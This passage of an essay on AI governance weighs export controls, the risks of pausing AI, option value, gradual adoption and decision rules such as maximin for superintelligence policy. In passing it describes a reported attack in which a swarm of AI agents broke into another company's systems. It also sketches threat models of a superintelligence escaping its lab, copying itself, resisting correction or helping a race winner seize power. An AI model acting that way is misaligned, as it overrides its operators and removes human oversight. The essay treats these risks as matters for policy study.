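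The rule therefore makes pacing possible but does not require it. In Anthropic's testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor governments can control in whether China closes the gap. Chinese developers can still look for algorithms that need fewer chips, and the rule gives them a stronger reason to do so. If they succeed, their methods would also help any secret project with few chips.

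Export controls may also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry made this accusation about an essay calling for both global coordination and tighter controls. Chinese experts quoted by Qi in the Global Times, a state newspaper, saw the American debate over slowing down as a disagreement about how best to contain China. A government that believes this will see little value in a world led by America, which moves its own incentives closer to those of a prisoner's dilemma.

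### A pause at the wrong time

Efforts to restrain AI development can also backfire domestically. Bostrom worries that people will regard an early pause as pointless and refuse a later one that would have done more good. If campaigners predict disaster and none comes, they may lose credibility even though the danger was real. A hasty law could produce "safety theater", with companies filling in forms instead of reducing risks. A pause that caused a recession could make people more hostile to one another. A bitter campaign could lead some supporters to violence or unite AI companies against safety researchers.

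The 2023 open letter calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments provides a partial test. Developers did not stop, and no catastrophe followed. Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares trying to learn from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The letter's failure evidently did not rule out later calls, since Amodei himself called for a slowdown in 2026, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed similar views.

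The 2023 call for a pause may have done little harm because nobody had to obey it. A compulsory pause that raised prices and ended jobs that year might have left far more resentment. Amodei attributes his change of mind to faster progress and to an attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Events like these can revive support for restraint, but a government that waits for them gives up the chance to prepare. Bostrom also mentions that a failed campaign could have side benefits, such as more money for safety research from people who consider a pause too drastic.

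### Technologies that states left alone

History suggests that states are capable of restraint, so a pause could happen and these dangers matter. Most of the countries that began or seriously considered nuclear weapons programmes gave them up. The United States and the Soviet Union both abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed.

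Grace adds civilian cases. Genetic engineers halted some of their own experiments in the 1970s and then agreed on guidelines. Few scientists have tried to clone people or edit the genes of human embryos, although a country that did so might gain an advantage over others. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him. Countries with very different politics reached similar limits on such work without a binding treaty.

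Such lists probably miss many cases, because people tend to forget technologies that nobody built. They may also include some that were never very tempting. A state that drops an expensive weapon of doubtful use has not shown that it would give up one that works. The great powers kept their nuclear arsenals while persuading other states not to acquire them, and the Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons after promising not to. Gene editing would take decades to strengthen a country, so no government had to fear that its neighbour would pull ahead within a year.

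AI is harder to give up than most of these technologies because it earns money at every stage of its development. A nuclear programme may cost a government billions before it produces results, whereas each new AI model attracts customers who pay for the next. The record is therefore better evidence that restraint is possible than that the United States and China will manage it.

Some past restraint on research may have done great harm. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Strep A kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows whether trials in those decades would have produced a working vaccine.

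## Which mistakes can be undone

The US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines eventually ended, and researchers can look for a vaccine again, but that can't help the people who died of the infection in the meantime. Restraint on AI would also have some effects that can be undone and some that can't. This complicates one of the most common arguments for restraint, that a pause, unlike a catastrophe, can be reversed. If that argument is right, uncertainty about AI is itself a reason to wait.

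### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea to environmental economics in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered an agency deciding whether to develop wild land. If the agency waits, it can still build later, but once it builds, nobody can restore the wilderness. Even an agency that doesn't mind taking risks will build too often if it compares only the average benefits of building and preserving, because it ignores the value of the choice it gives up.

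Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. A planner who treats the average of every uncertain outcome as certain will choose irreversible projects too often.

An invented example applies this to AI. A government decides whether to allow the release of a powerful system that nobody can withdraw afterwards. Release brings a benefit of 10 now. The system later proves either safe, with probability 0.7, which brings another 20, or dangerous, with probability 0.3, which causes a loss of 60. If the government waits to find out which, it forgoes the 10 but releases the system only if it is safe.

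> Release now = 10 + (0.7 × 20) − (0.3 × 60) = 6
>
> Hold back = 0.7 × 20 = 14

Holding back is better if the pause is certain to end, even though releasing does more good than harm on average. If the pause might become permanent, with probability *s*, and a permanent pause is worth nothing, holding back is worth 14 × (1 − *s*), so releasing now is better once *s* exceeds about 57 per cent.

The result also depends on the government learning something during the pause. If it learns nothing, a later release is worth 14 − 18, or −4, so it will never release the system and holding back yields nothing. Releasing the system at the start would have yielded 6.

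Whether a release can be undone matters just as much. Suppose the government has probability *w* of withdrawing a dangerous system before it does any damage. Releasing now would then be worth 6 + 18*w*, which is more than 14 once *w* exceeds 44 per cent. A company can switch off a model it runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026, but not one whose weights it has published. Option value is therefore a stronger argument against publishing weights than against selling access to the same model, provided the model cannot escape or do its damage before anyone notices.

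The 57 per cent threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. In the table, one payoff changes at a time while the probabilities stay the same.

| Later gain if safe | Later loss if dangerous | Release now | Hold back, if the pause ends | Release wins if the chance of permanence exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 60 | 6 | 14 | 57% |
| 200 | 60 | 132 | 140 | 6% |
| 20 | 600 | −156 | 14 | Never |

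Someone who expects superintelligence to end most disease and ageing may think the middle row best describes the choice. In that row, even a small risk of a permanent ban is a good reason not to pause. The bottom row better fits the view of someone who gives most weight to extinction. There, even a ban that is certain to last forever is better than release, because it yields zero instead of a large loss. People who disagree about permanent pauses may therefore agree on how likely they are.

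### Sunstein's principle and the economists' reply

Sunstein turned option value into a legal principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who face an irreversible harm but lack information about its size and likelihood should pay for the ability to prevent it later. He compares this to buying a financial option, where an investor pays a small sum now for the right to make a purchase later. Unlike the strong precautionary principle he had criticised, this one limits how much regulators should pay. In the example above, the limit for the delay is 8, the difference between 14 and 6.

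Sunstein also points out that almost any loss is irreversible in some sense, since even a wasted afternoon cannot be recovered. His principle therefore requires judging which losses are serious enough, or hard enough to make up for, to deserve special protection. This matters for AI because the deaths that continue during a pause in AI development are irreversible too.

Economists pointed out, and Sunstein accepts, that regulation can be irreversible too. A power company that installs expensive pollution controls cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Charles Kolstad simulated climate policy in *Learning and Stock Effects in Environmental Regulation* (1996) and found that this sunk investment mattered more than the irreversibility of emissions, so the results favoured weaker controls at first. Robert Pindyck explained in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental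 Policy* (2000) that sunk costs are a reason to wait before regulating, while permanent damage is a reason to regulate early, and which effect is larger depends on the case.

Neither economist was considering human extinction, which is more permanent than any warming they modelled, but their point applies to the details of an AI treaty. A licensing rule for large training runs is easy to undo, because a legislature can repeal it and the companies will still have their chips and staff. A treaty that destroys chips, breaks up research teams and creates a powerful inspectorate is much harder to reverse.

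Japan and Germany both shut down nuclear reactors after Fukushima for fear of a nuclear accident, but only Japan kept much of its ability to reverse the decision. It kept many of its idle reactors in working order, and utilities have restarted more than a dozen since 2015. Germany began to dismantle its reactors as they closed, so returning to nuclear power would cost it far more.

Governments can also prepare for restraint without restraining anyone yet. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that the research organisation RAND has proposed such a strategy for the United States. Because nobody knows how AI will develop, RAND wants the country to spend money now on keeping its options open. The strategy includes tools for seeing who has how much computing power, technology for verifying possible agreements, and emergency plans. A government that doubts it will ever need a treaty could still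 want these as insurance. However, RAND's stated aims include American geopolitical advantage, so other countries may not welcome all the options the strategy would preserve.

The ability to pause can also be lost. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, puts the chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), where he speaks as a private citizen, he argues that the leading companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal the system, and the companies would then have to keep racing even if they noticed their models becoming dangerous. If he is right, racing ahead with poor security removes the option to pause, which a later government might badly need.

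### What a pause has to teach

The example assumed that a pause always reveals whether the system is safe. Let *q* be the chance that it does. If the answer never comes, the government keeps the system off the market and gains nothing, so:

> Value of holding back = 14 × *q* × (1 − *s*)

Even if a pause could never become permanent, *q* would have to exceed 43 per cent for holding back to be better than release. A longer pause gives researchers more time to find the answer, but it probably also makes the restriction harder to remove. The figures below are invented to illustrate this tradeoff.

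| Length of pause | Chance of an answer | Chance of permanence | Value of holding back | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 40% | 5% | 5.3 | Release (6) |
| 10 years | 80% | 25% | 8.4 | Hold back |
| 30 years | 90% | 60% | 5.0 | Release (6) |

The middle option comes out best here, but slightly different guesses would change that. The calculation leaves out the extra deaths during a longer wait, but it also undervalues short pauses, because safety research can make a system less dangerous without settling whether it is safe.

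Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that a short pause would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, even if AI helps with the safety research. He proposes pausing now and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. This keeps the pause reversible, but it depends on American officials being able to tell a failed negotiation from a slow one.

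A pause also stops some kinds of learning. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) carries the headline quotation "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." In the discussion, the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at around 20 per cent, while fellow researcher Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50. A worldwide pause would not show which of them was right, because it would halt the progress they are trying to predict. It might still help researchers understand existing systems.

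### Adopting a technology gradually

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied a middle course between a pause and a full release in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology such as generative AI makes every sector of the economy more productive, but people might misuse it with disastrous results. If that happens, some sectors already using the technology may be unable to stop. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe.

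The best policy in this model is gradual adoption, usually slow at first and faster later. Sectors where misuse would do little damage should adopt first. When the possible damage is large and grows in step with productivity, it may be best to adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because committing too early to a more powerful technology does more harm. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because other people bear some of the damage. A single rule for all sectors helps but is generally not enough, because the danger differs between sectors.

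Years without a disaster are stronger evidence that a technology is safe if a dangerous one would cause disasters often. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 12 per cent, and after ten years to about 4 per cent. If the annual chance of a disaster from a dangerous technology were only 2 per cent, ten years without one would reduce the chance that the technology is dangerous from 30 to just 26 per cent. Gradual adoption is therefore a much better way to learn about common harms, such as fraud, than about rare ones.

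In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence about a technology's harms arrives over time, regardless of how many people use it. Joshua Gans objects to this in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025). If people discover harms mainly by using AI, faster adoption may be better because it reveals problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger when users can later stop using the technology. Gans is probably right about errors in a customer service system, which appear in use and can be fixed by the company. His argument does not support learning about loss of control by trial and error, because people may not get a second attempt.

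Regulators often don't know how fast anyone can learn, and the companies that know most may have reasons to mislead them. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) looked for rules that would give the regulator the best guarantee even if learning went as badly as possible. They found that two simple rules, a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experiments, can together do this. The quota lets companies learn something while limiting how far they can go if they are wrong. This resembles the regulatory sandboxes that Kaivanto recommends.

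All these schemes work best when an AI system does damage roughly in proportion to its use. A government can let banks adopt a system before hospitals do, and learn from the banks' mistakes. But superintelligence might escape from the laboratory that built it before any sector had adopted it. Limits on its development would then matter much more than limits on its use.

### Sorting the outcomes

The claim that governments can lift a pause but nobody can reverse a catastrophe compares the mildest result of restraint with the worst result of openness. The table includes the other results of both.

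| Outcome | More likely under | Can people reverse it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction | Openness | No |
| Loss of control | Openness | Probably not, if the AI can resist correction |
| Published weights | Openness | Nobody can recall the copies, but defences can reduce the harm |
| Deaths during a delay | Restraint | No, but the survivors can end the delay |
| Lasting tyranny | Either | Perhaps, after a very long time |
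| A temporary pause that becomes a permanent ban | Restraint | Yes, as long as people survive and are free to change the rule |

Loss of control can be reversible or permanent. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, people can switch it off and repair the damage. They might be unable to stop a superintelligent system that had copied itself to many places and could anticipate their attempts. Such a system might also leave people alive but without the power to choose a different future, which would be as permanent as extinction.

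Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, but its consequences can change afterwards. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing AI, notes that a model whose weights are widely available could become more dangerous as people find ways to improve it after training. A model that passed every test at release might therefore fail the same tests two years later. The danger could also shrink as defenders fix the weaknesses that the model can exploit. Anyone judging a release has to predict both trends, and a mistake in either direction is hard to correct.

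The usual claim that a pause can be undone is too simple, mainly because people die during the delay. Lifting a pause after five years does nothing for patients who died in the fourth. If superintelligence would have saved even a tenth of the 62 million people who die each year, about 31 million people would die during a five-year pause who could have been saved. These deaths count fully against restraint. They still differ from extinction, which would kill everyone, because the survivors of a harmful pause can learn from the mistake and change course.

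After extinction, lasting tyranny would be the hardest outcome to undo, because a regime that controlled the whole world could prevent anyone from correcting its mistakes. Restraining AI development could lead to such a regime, but so could an AI race, since the winner might gain the same power.

The usual claim is therefore strongest for a short pause on the most advanced systems that is enforced through chips and leaves existing medical AI alone. Such a pause would cause few deaths, and its enforcers would need only limited powers. The claim is much weaker for a treaty that restricts research for decades, because many of the treaty's effects would be permanent by the time a government repealed it.

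### How a short pause could become permanent

Governments may never lift a pause, even if they are free to. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom worries that a moratorium presented as brief "calcifies into a de facto permaban".

Leaders who had agreed to launch superintelligence on a certain date might postpone it when the day arrived, set a new date, and then do the same again, because people tend to treat immediate unpleasantness as far worse than the same unpleasantness later. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Ordinary impatience would explain the swimmer's hesitation only if the discount rate were about 50 per cent a minute.

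The other way doesn't require anyone to be inconsistent. The people who decide on a launch are seldom very old or very sick, so waiting a few decades may suit each of them. By then, a new group of fairly young and healthy people will be in charge, with their own reasons to wait.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement when several developers could launch superintelligence. He is more worried about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. A moratorium that officials adopt for technical reasons is also easier to end than one that follows a mass movement against superintelligence itself. The risk of endless postponement is greatest under a tightly enforced worldwide ban, because development could not continue elsewhere and show that the ban was unnecessary. The risk would be smaller if the United States and China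 only suspended large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a "Plan A" for a global pause that would ideally last for decades. Its supporters would use the time to do safety research or raise human intelligence, or would "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely. But according to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a treaty with no end date, seem to want superintelligence eventually. Governments negotiating a pause should therefore find out whether their partners would consider a permanent pause a failure or the goal.

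Some past restrictions on biology ended quickly, and others have lasted. The genetic engineers' halt in the 1970s ended within a year, after a meeting at Asilomar, in California, and their methods soon produced human insulin and a large industry. Many countries have banned human cloning and the editing of inherited genes for decades, and it is unclear whether they will ever lift those bans. Demand probably explains part of the difference, since millions of patients needed insulin and very few people want a clone. AI has far more customers than cloning, but if governments banned only superintelligence, companies could keep earning money from weaker models, which might reduce the pressure to lift the ban.

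### Whether lost momentum would return

A pause might also do lasting damage by driving investors away. The LessWrong forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress is driven only by Moore's law, the long-run fall in the cost of computing, and by growing investment, which depends on momentum, the cost of debt and market sentiment. Once investors lose confidence, restarting the process would be difficult, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a period when funding dries up. The post concludes that this may be the best chance humanity will ever have to build superintelligence, and that never building it would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

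Suppose this is right about investors, and cheaper hardware were the only remaining source of progress. Each year, the same money buys about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before, so a training run 100 times larger would become affordable after about 18 years. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, that would take about three years. An AI winter would therefore add about 15 years, a delay that would be terrible for many patients but not permanent. Better algorithms would shorten the wait, though they would arrive more slowly with less funding. AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and it recovered both times.

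It is also doubtful that every pause would cause an AI winter. AI companies have to fund successive research cycles while building enough data centres to serve their customers. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, reports that a coordinated slowdown could ease this strain, although there is no public evidence that this is why the companies' leaders called for one. A company that stops training larger models can still sell the ones it has. Its share price might fall anyway, because investors are also paying for the models they expect next. A pause with clear conditions for resuming would probably worry investors less than one without them.

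Skills are harder to rebuild than budgets, but a pause need not make skilled people leave. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause by a single company that would resume training if others did not follow. The company's researchers would move to safety work and products instead of losing their jobs. They might forget little in two years, though the most ambitious could leave for a competitor that had not paused.

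### A delayed good and a lost one

Katja Grace (2026) gives the broadest reply in *Live disagreements with people around me*. Grace thinks it unlikely that people would stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time, because they will not forget about superintelligence if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Grace compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. Grace also questions why the present generation should trust itself with the decision so much more than it trusts later ones, but admits that this view may be missing something, because the disagreement seems so strange.

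Commercial and military incentives support Grace's prediction. The first developer to resume could win customers from every competitor, and armed forces would still want to know what a stronger system could do for them. The same incentives encourage cheating, so a pause that survives them for a few years might have enforcement strong enough to last much longer. Making a treaty harder to evade will often make it harder to end. Critics can reasonably fear that a weak pause will collapse and that a strong one will become permanent, but a single pause is unlikely to do both.

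Grace's argument is also more convincing when applied to humanity as a whole than to the people alive today. To see why, suppose governments have the same chance of lifting a pause each year.

| Yearly chance of lifting the pause | Still in force after 40 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 13% | 0.6% | Less than 0.1% |
| 2% | 45% | 13% | 2% |
| 1% | 67% | 37% | 13% |

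In Bostrom's model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left to live, so a pause longer than that is effectively permanent for most of them. If the pause has a 1 per cent chance of being lifted each year, it has a 67 per cent chance of lasting more than 40 years. This is above the 57 per cent threshold in the original example, so someone who counts only existing people would choose release. Someone who also counts later generations would care more about the 13 per cent chance that the pause is still in force after two centuries, and would hold back. To them, a century's delay is a large loss but leaves most of the future intact, as long as nothing else destroys civilisation first.

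The yearly chance of a ban ending would not stay constant. Stigma could make a ban harder to lift as it ages, while cheaper chips could make it impossible to enforce. The few comparable bans, on cloning, vaccines and genetic engineering, are too different from one another to provide a reliable estimate. A government deciding whether to pause would therefore have to guess how likely its successors would be to ever end the pause.

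## Decision rules when every option could end in catastrophe

Governments may have to choose between restraint and openness without knowing how long a pause would last or how dangerous superintelligence would be. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices. All of them start from the three inputs that Manski (2026) sets out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*: the available options, the possible states of the world, and the value of each option in each state.

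In the invented example below, a group of governments can race to superintelligence, ban it permanently, or pace its development. They don't know whether alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) is hard or easy, or whether a treaty's enforcers would abuse their power. Scores run from 0 (extinction or something equally bad) to 100, and a score of 10 or less counts as a catastrophe.

| Option | Alignment hard, enforcement legitimate | Hard, abused | Easy, legitimate | Easy, abused |
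| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Permanent ban | 40 | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| Pacing | 60 | 10 | 90 | 50 |

The result of racing depends only on how hard alignment is, because there is no treaty for anyone to abuse. Under a ban, nobody builds superintelligence, so the result depends only on how the enforcers behave. Pacing ends in catastrophe only if alignment is hard and the enforcers abuse the treaty. If alignment turns out to be easy, the treaty can end early, which limits the damage that bad enforcers can do.

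A rule against any option that might end in catastrophe rules out all three options, which is the paralysis Sunstein described. Other rules do select an option, though different rules may select different ones.

### What each rule chooses

Expected value is the average score, weighted by the probability of each state. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that enforcers would abuse their power, whether alignment is hard or easy, and let *h* be the chance that alignment is hard. Pacing then averages 45 if alignment is hard and 78 if it is easy, so:

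> Race = 100 × (1 − *h*)
>
> Permanent ban = (0.7 × 40) + (0.3 × 5) = 29.5
>
> Pacing = 45*h* + 78 × (1 − *h*) = 78 − 33*h*

Racing has the highest expected value when *h* is below about 33 per cent, and pacing has the highest above that. If *h* is 20 per cent, the expected values are 80 for racing, 71.4 for pacing and 29.5 for the ban.

Maximin ignores probabilities and selects the option with the highest worst-case score. The worst-case scores are 0 for racing, 5 for the ban and 10 for pacing, so maximin selects pacing.

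Minimax regret also doesn't require probabilities. An option's regret in a given state is the difference between its score and the best score available in that state, and the rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Racing's largest regret is 60, which occurs when alignment is hard and pacing would have scored 60. The ban and pacing both have their largest regret when alignment is easy and the enforcers abuse their power, at 95 for the ban and 50 for pacing. Pacing is therefore the best option under this rule too.

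The fourth rule is to minimise the chance of catastrophe. With *h* at 20 per cent, that chance is 20 per cent for racing, 30 per cent for the ban and 6 per cent for pacing. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends a strict version, in which developers proceed slowly until existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001 per cent a century. It argues that extinction could lose humanity the cosmos, which is far more than the galaxy that some say is lost with each year of delay. Pacing has the lowest chance of catastrophe in the example, but 6 per cent is still 6,000 times that limit. Treating the limit as a ceiling would again forbid all three options.

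At 20 per cent, expected value favours racing and the other rules favour pacing. Racing scores 8.6 points higher on average but raises the probability of catastrophe by 14 percentage points. Anyone who takes the scores literally should accept that trade. Refusing it may mean rejecting expected value, or only thinking that 0 is too high a score for extinction.

Maximin and minimax regret agree here, but they often disagree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, be unnecessary, or fail, but it would harm land animals in every case. The death of the lake is valued at −12 and the harm to animals at −5.

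The worst outcome of adding the chemical is therefore −17, with a dead lake and sick animals, while the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so doing nothing is the maximin choice. But the largest regret from doing nothing is 7, if the chemical would have worked. Adding the chemical is the minimax regret choice because its largest regret is only 5.

Hansson considers maximin the properly precautionary rule, because precaution means avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. That is an advantage in AI governance, since forgone cures are a large part of the case against restraint. But to use minimax regret, analysts must say how much worse one outcome is than another, whereas maximin only requires them to rank outcomes from best to worst.

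### How the scores decide the ranking

Pacing scores higher than the ban in every column of the table, which decision theorists call dominance. Manski reports that they agree nobody should choose a dominated option. This rules out the ban whatever the probabilities, leaving a choice between racing and pacing. But the scores are invented, so this result is not evidence about actual bans. Someone who expects a pacing agreement to collapse into a race would give pacing much lower scores.

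Small changes to the scores can alter the choice, as the table shows. Each row makes one change to the original example, with *h* at 20 per cent and the chance of abuse at 30 per cent.

| Change | Expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret | Lowest chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Race | Pacing | Pacing | Pacing |
| Pacing's worst score is 3, not 10 | Race | Ban | Pacing | Pacing |
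| Pacing scores 10, not 50, if alignment is easy and enforcers abuse their power | Race | Pacing | Race | Race |
| Racing scores 75, not 100, if alignment is easy | Pacing | Pacing | Pacing | Pacing |

In the second row, maximin switches to the ban because the ban's worst score is now 2 points higher than pacing's, even though pacing scores 20, 50 and 45 points higher in the other three states. The usual complaint against maximin is that it disregards such differences, and here the complaint seems fair. Nobody can compare two catastrophes precisely enough for a 2-point gap to decide global policy.

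The third row assumes that abusive enforcers would do as much damage when alignment is easy as when it is hard, perhaps because they refuse to give up their power once the danger has passed. Pacing then ends in catastrophe whenever there is abuse, which has a 30 per cent chance of happening, while racing has a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Two of the three cautious rules now favour racing.

The last row adds the possibility that the winner of a race seizes power. If such a takeover has a value of 0 and its chance is above 22 per cent, pacing has a higher expected value than racing no matter how easy alignment is. The original table therefore favoured racing, because it included the danger of concentrated power only for the treaty.

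Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. For example, a fourth policy might score 0 in every state except the one where alignment is easy and enforcers abuse their power, where it scores 115. Adding it to the original table raises pacing's largest regret from 50 to 65, because 115 becomes the best available score in that state. Racing's largest regret stays at 60, so racing wins. Negotiators could exploit this by adding extravagant proposals to the list.

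The result also depends on the cut-off for catastrophe. If it were 9 instead of 10, no outcome of pacing would count as catastrophic, and the rule that forbade every option would permit only pacing.

### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only in special circumstances, which he takes from John Rawls's work on justice. In their fullest form there are four conditions:

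1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or the estimates are very unreliable.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

In one of his examples, the first option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people who didn't know the probabilities would choose the second, because they would tolerate a slap on the wrist and wouldn't think an extra $50 was worth the danger of being shot.

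Gardiner (2004) argues that climate change plausibly meets the conditions, because some possible outcomes are catastrophic and the probabilities of abrupt changes are unknown. He cites an estimate that stabilising emissions would cost about 2 per cent of world production. He also quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that with such a loss Americans would double their income by 2062 instead of 2060. We can reasonably say that people care little about a two-year delay in getting richer when the alternative might be disaster.

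The second condition fails when every option has an unacceptable outcome. In the original table, maximin guarantees governments only a score of 10, which is a catastrophe. They care a great deal about gains above that, because those gains are the difference between disaster and a tolerable future. The third condition still holds, since racing and the ban both have unacceptable outcomes, but it no longer distinguishes them from the chosen option. Gardiner's principle therefore doesn't apply here, so it doesn't recommend pacing.

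The condition would also be in doubt if restraint could do only moderate harm, because many people expect superintelligence to cure most diseases and would not say they care little about that gain.

Other moral arguments for precaution rely on the same contrast between a disaster and a mere expense. The encyclopedia describes one about climate change by the philosopher Catriona McKinnon. She compares "Unnecessary Expenditure", in which people take precautions they turn out not to need, with "Methane Nightmare", in which they take none and the planet becomes nearly uninhabitable. She argues that justice requires guarding against the second, even without probabilities. Like Steel's consistency test, her argument supports a reporting requirement, which at worst wastes money, but not an enforcement body that might become a tyranny.

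Maximin ranks options by their worst outcomes, so it cannot choose among them when those outcomes are equally bad. Phillips-Robins (2022) makes this point about pandemics in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*. Many policies would make a pandemic less likely, but none could rule one out, so every policy has the same worst case. Similarly, if human extinction remains possible under racing, pacing and a ban, maximin cannot choose among them, even if the chance of extinction is one in five under racing and one in a thousand under pacing.

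Philosophers also dispute whether any single rule expresses what people mean by precaution. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, counts both maximin and minimax regret as forms of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's claim to have found the core of precaution, and holds that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better. This dispute is a good reason not to equate what maximin recommends with what caution recommends.

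### Catastrophes that are merely possible

Manson objects that a merely possible catastrophe could rule out a precaution as easily as the activity the precaution targets. Gardiner's fourth condition avoids this problem by requiring that the outcomes be realistic.

Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, compare this with a well-known reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in the Christian God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. The reply is that God might punish those who believe only to protect themselves. The mere possibility of hell is then a reason both to believe and not to believe, so it doesn't help anyone choose between the two.

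It is just as easy to imagine how either choice in AI policy could end in catastrophe. A compute cap might cause a recession, the recession might bring a reckless government to power, and that government might start a nuclear war. Without the cap, a company might build a system that kills everyone. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule out an option, governments must both adopt the cap and reject it.

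The usual reply is that only plausible dangers count. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, scholars of precaution who agree on little else accept that a threat must be realistic and not "a far-fetched fantasy". But it is difficult to decide how plausible a threat must be. Turner and Hartzell point out that with a low threshold Manson's objection applies again, while a high one requires the evidence that is missing. With a high threshold, a principle for acting under scientific uncertainty would stop applying wherever the science is uncertain.

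Phillips-Robins adds that the right threshold depends on what is at stake. A 0.01 per cent chance of a nuclear plant accident might be acceptable even though a 0.001 per cent chance of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. Setting such thresholds requires probabilities, and an agency that has them might as well do an ordinary cost–benefit analysis.

This goes a little too far, because plausibility depends partly on the kind of evidence, not only on the odds. The philosopher David Resnik, whose view the encyclopedia summarises, judges a threat by criteria such as its coherence with existing scientific knowledge, its explanatory power, and precedents. A danger can pass this test and still be extremely unlikely. The test can at least exclude purely imaginary stories, like the one about the recession and the nuclear war, without estimating their probability.

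Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Managers at the company that made the booster rockets overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold, and seven people died. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a crude upper limit on acceptable risk based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. Critics who dismiss extinction from AI would need to be that confident, and Price doubts they have checked whether they are.

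The argument works well against its target, a 2023 editorial in *Nature* against talking about an AI doomsday. It shows that the danger deserves attention, but it can't show that restraint is the answer, because its low threshold of plausibility applies to lasting tyranny as well. Both dangers meet any sensible threshold, since many leading AI researchers worry about loss of control, and totalitarian states have existed, even if none has ruled the world. A plausibility test therefore removes Manson's fanciful catastrophes from the comparison but leaves a serious one on each side.

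### Sunstein on unknown probabilities

Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein (2005), in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, recommended maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, for catastrophic risks of this kind. In a 2024 article, with AI as one of his main examples, he set out when the rule makes sense and when it does not.

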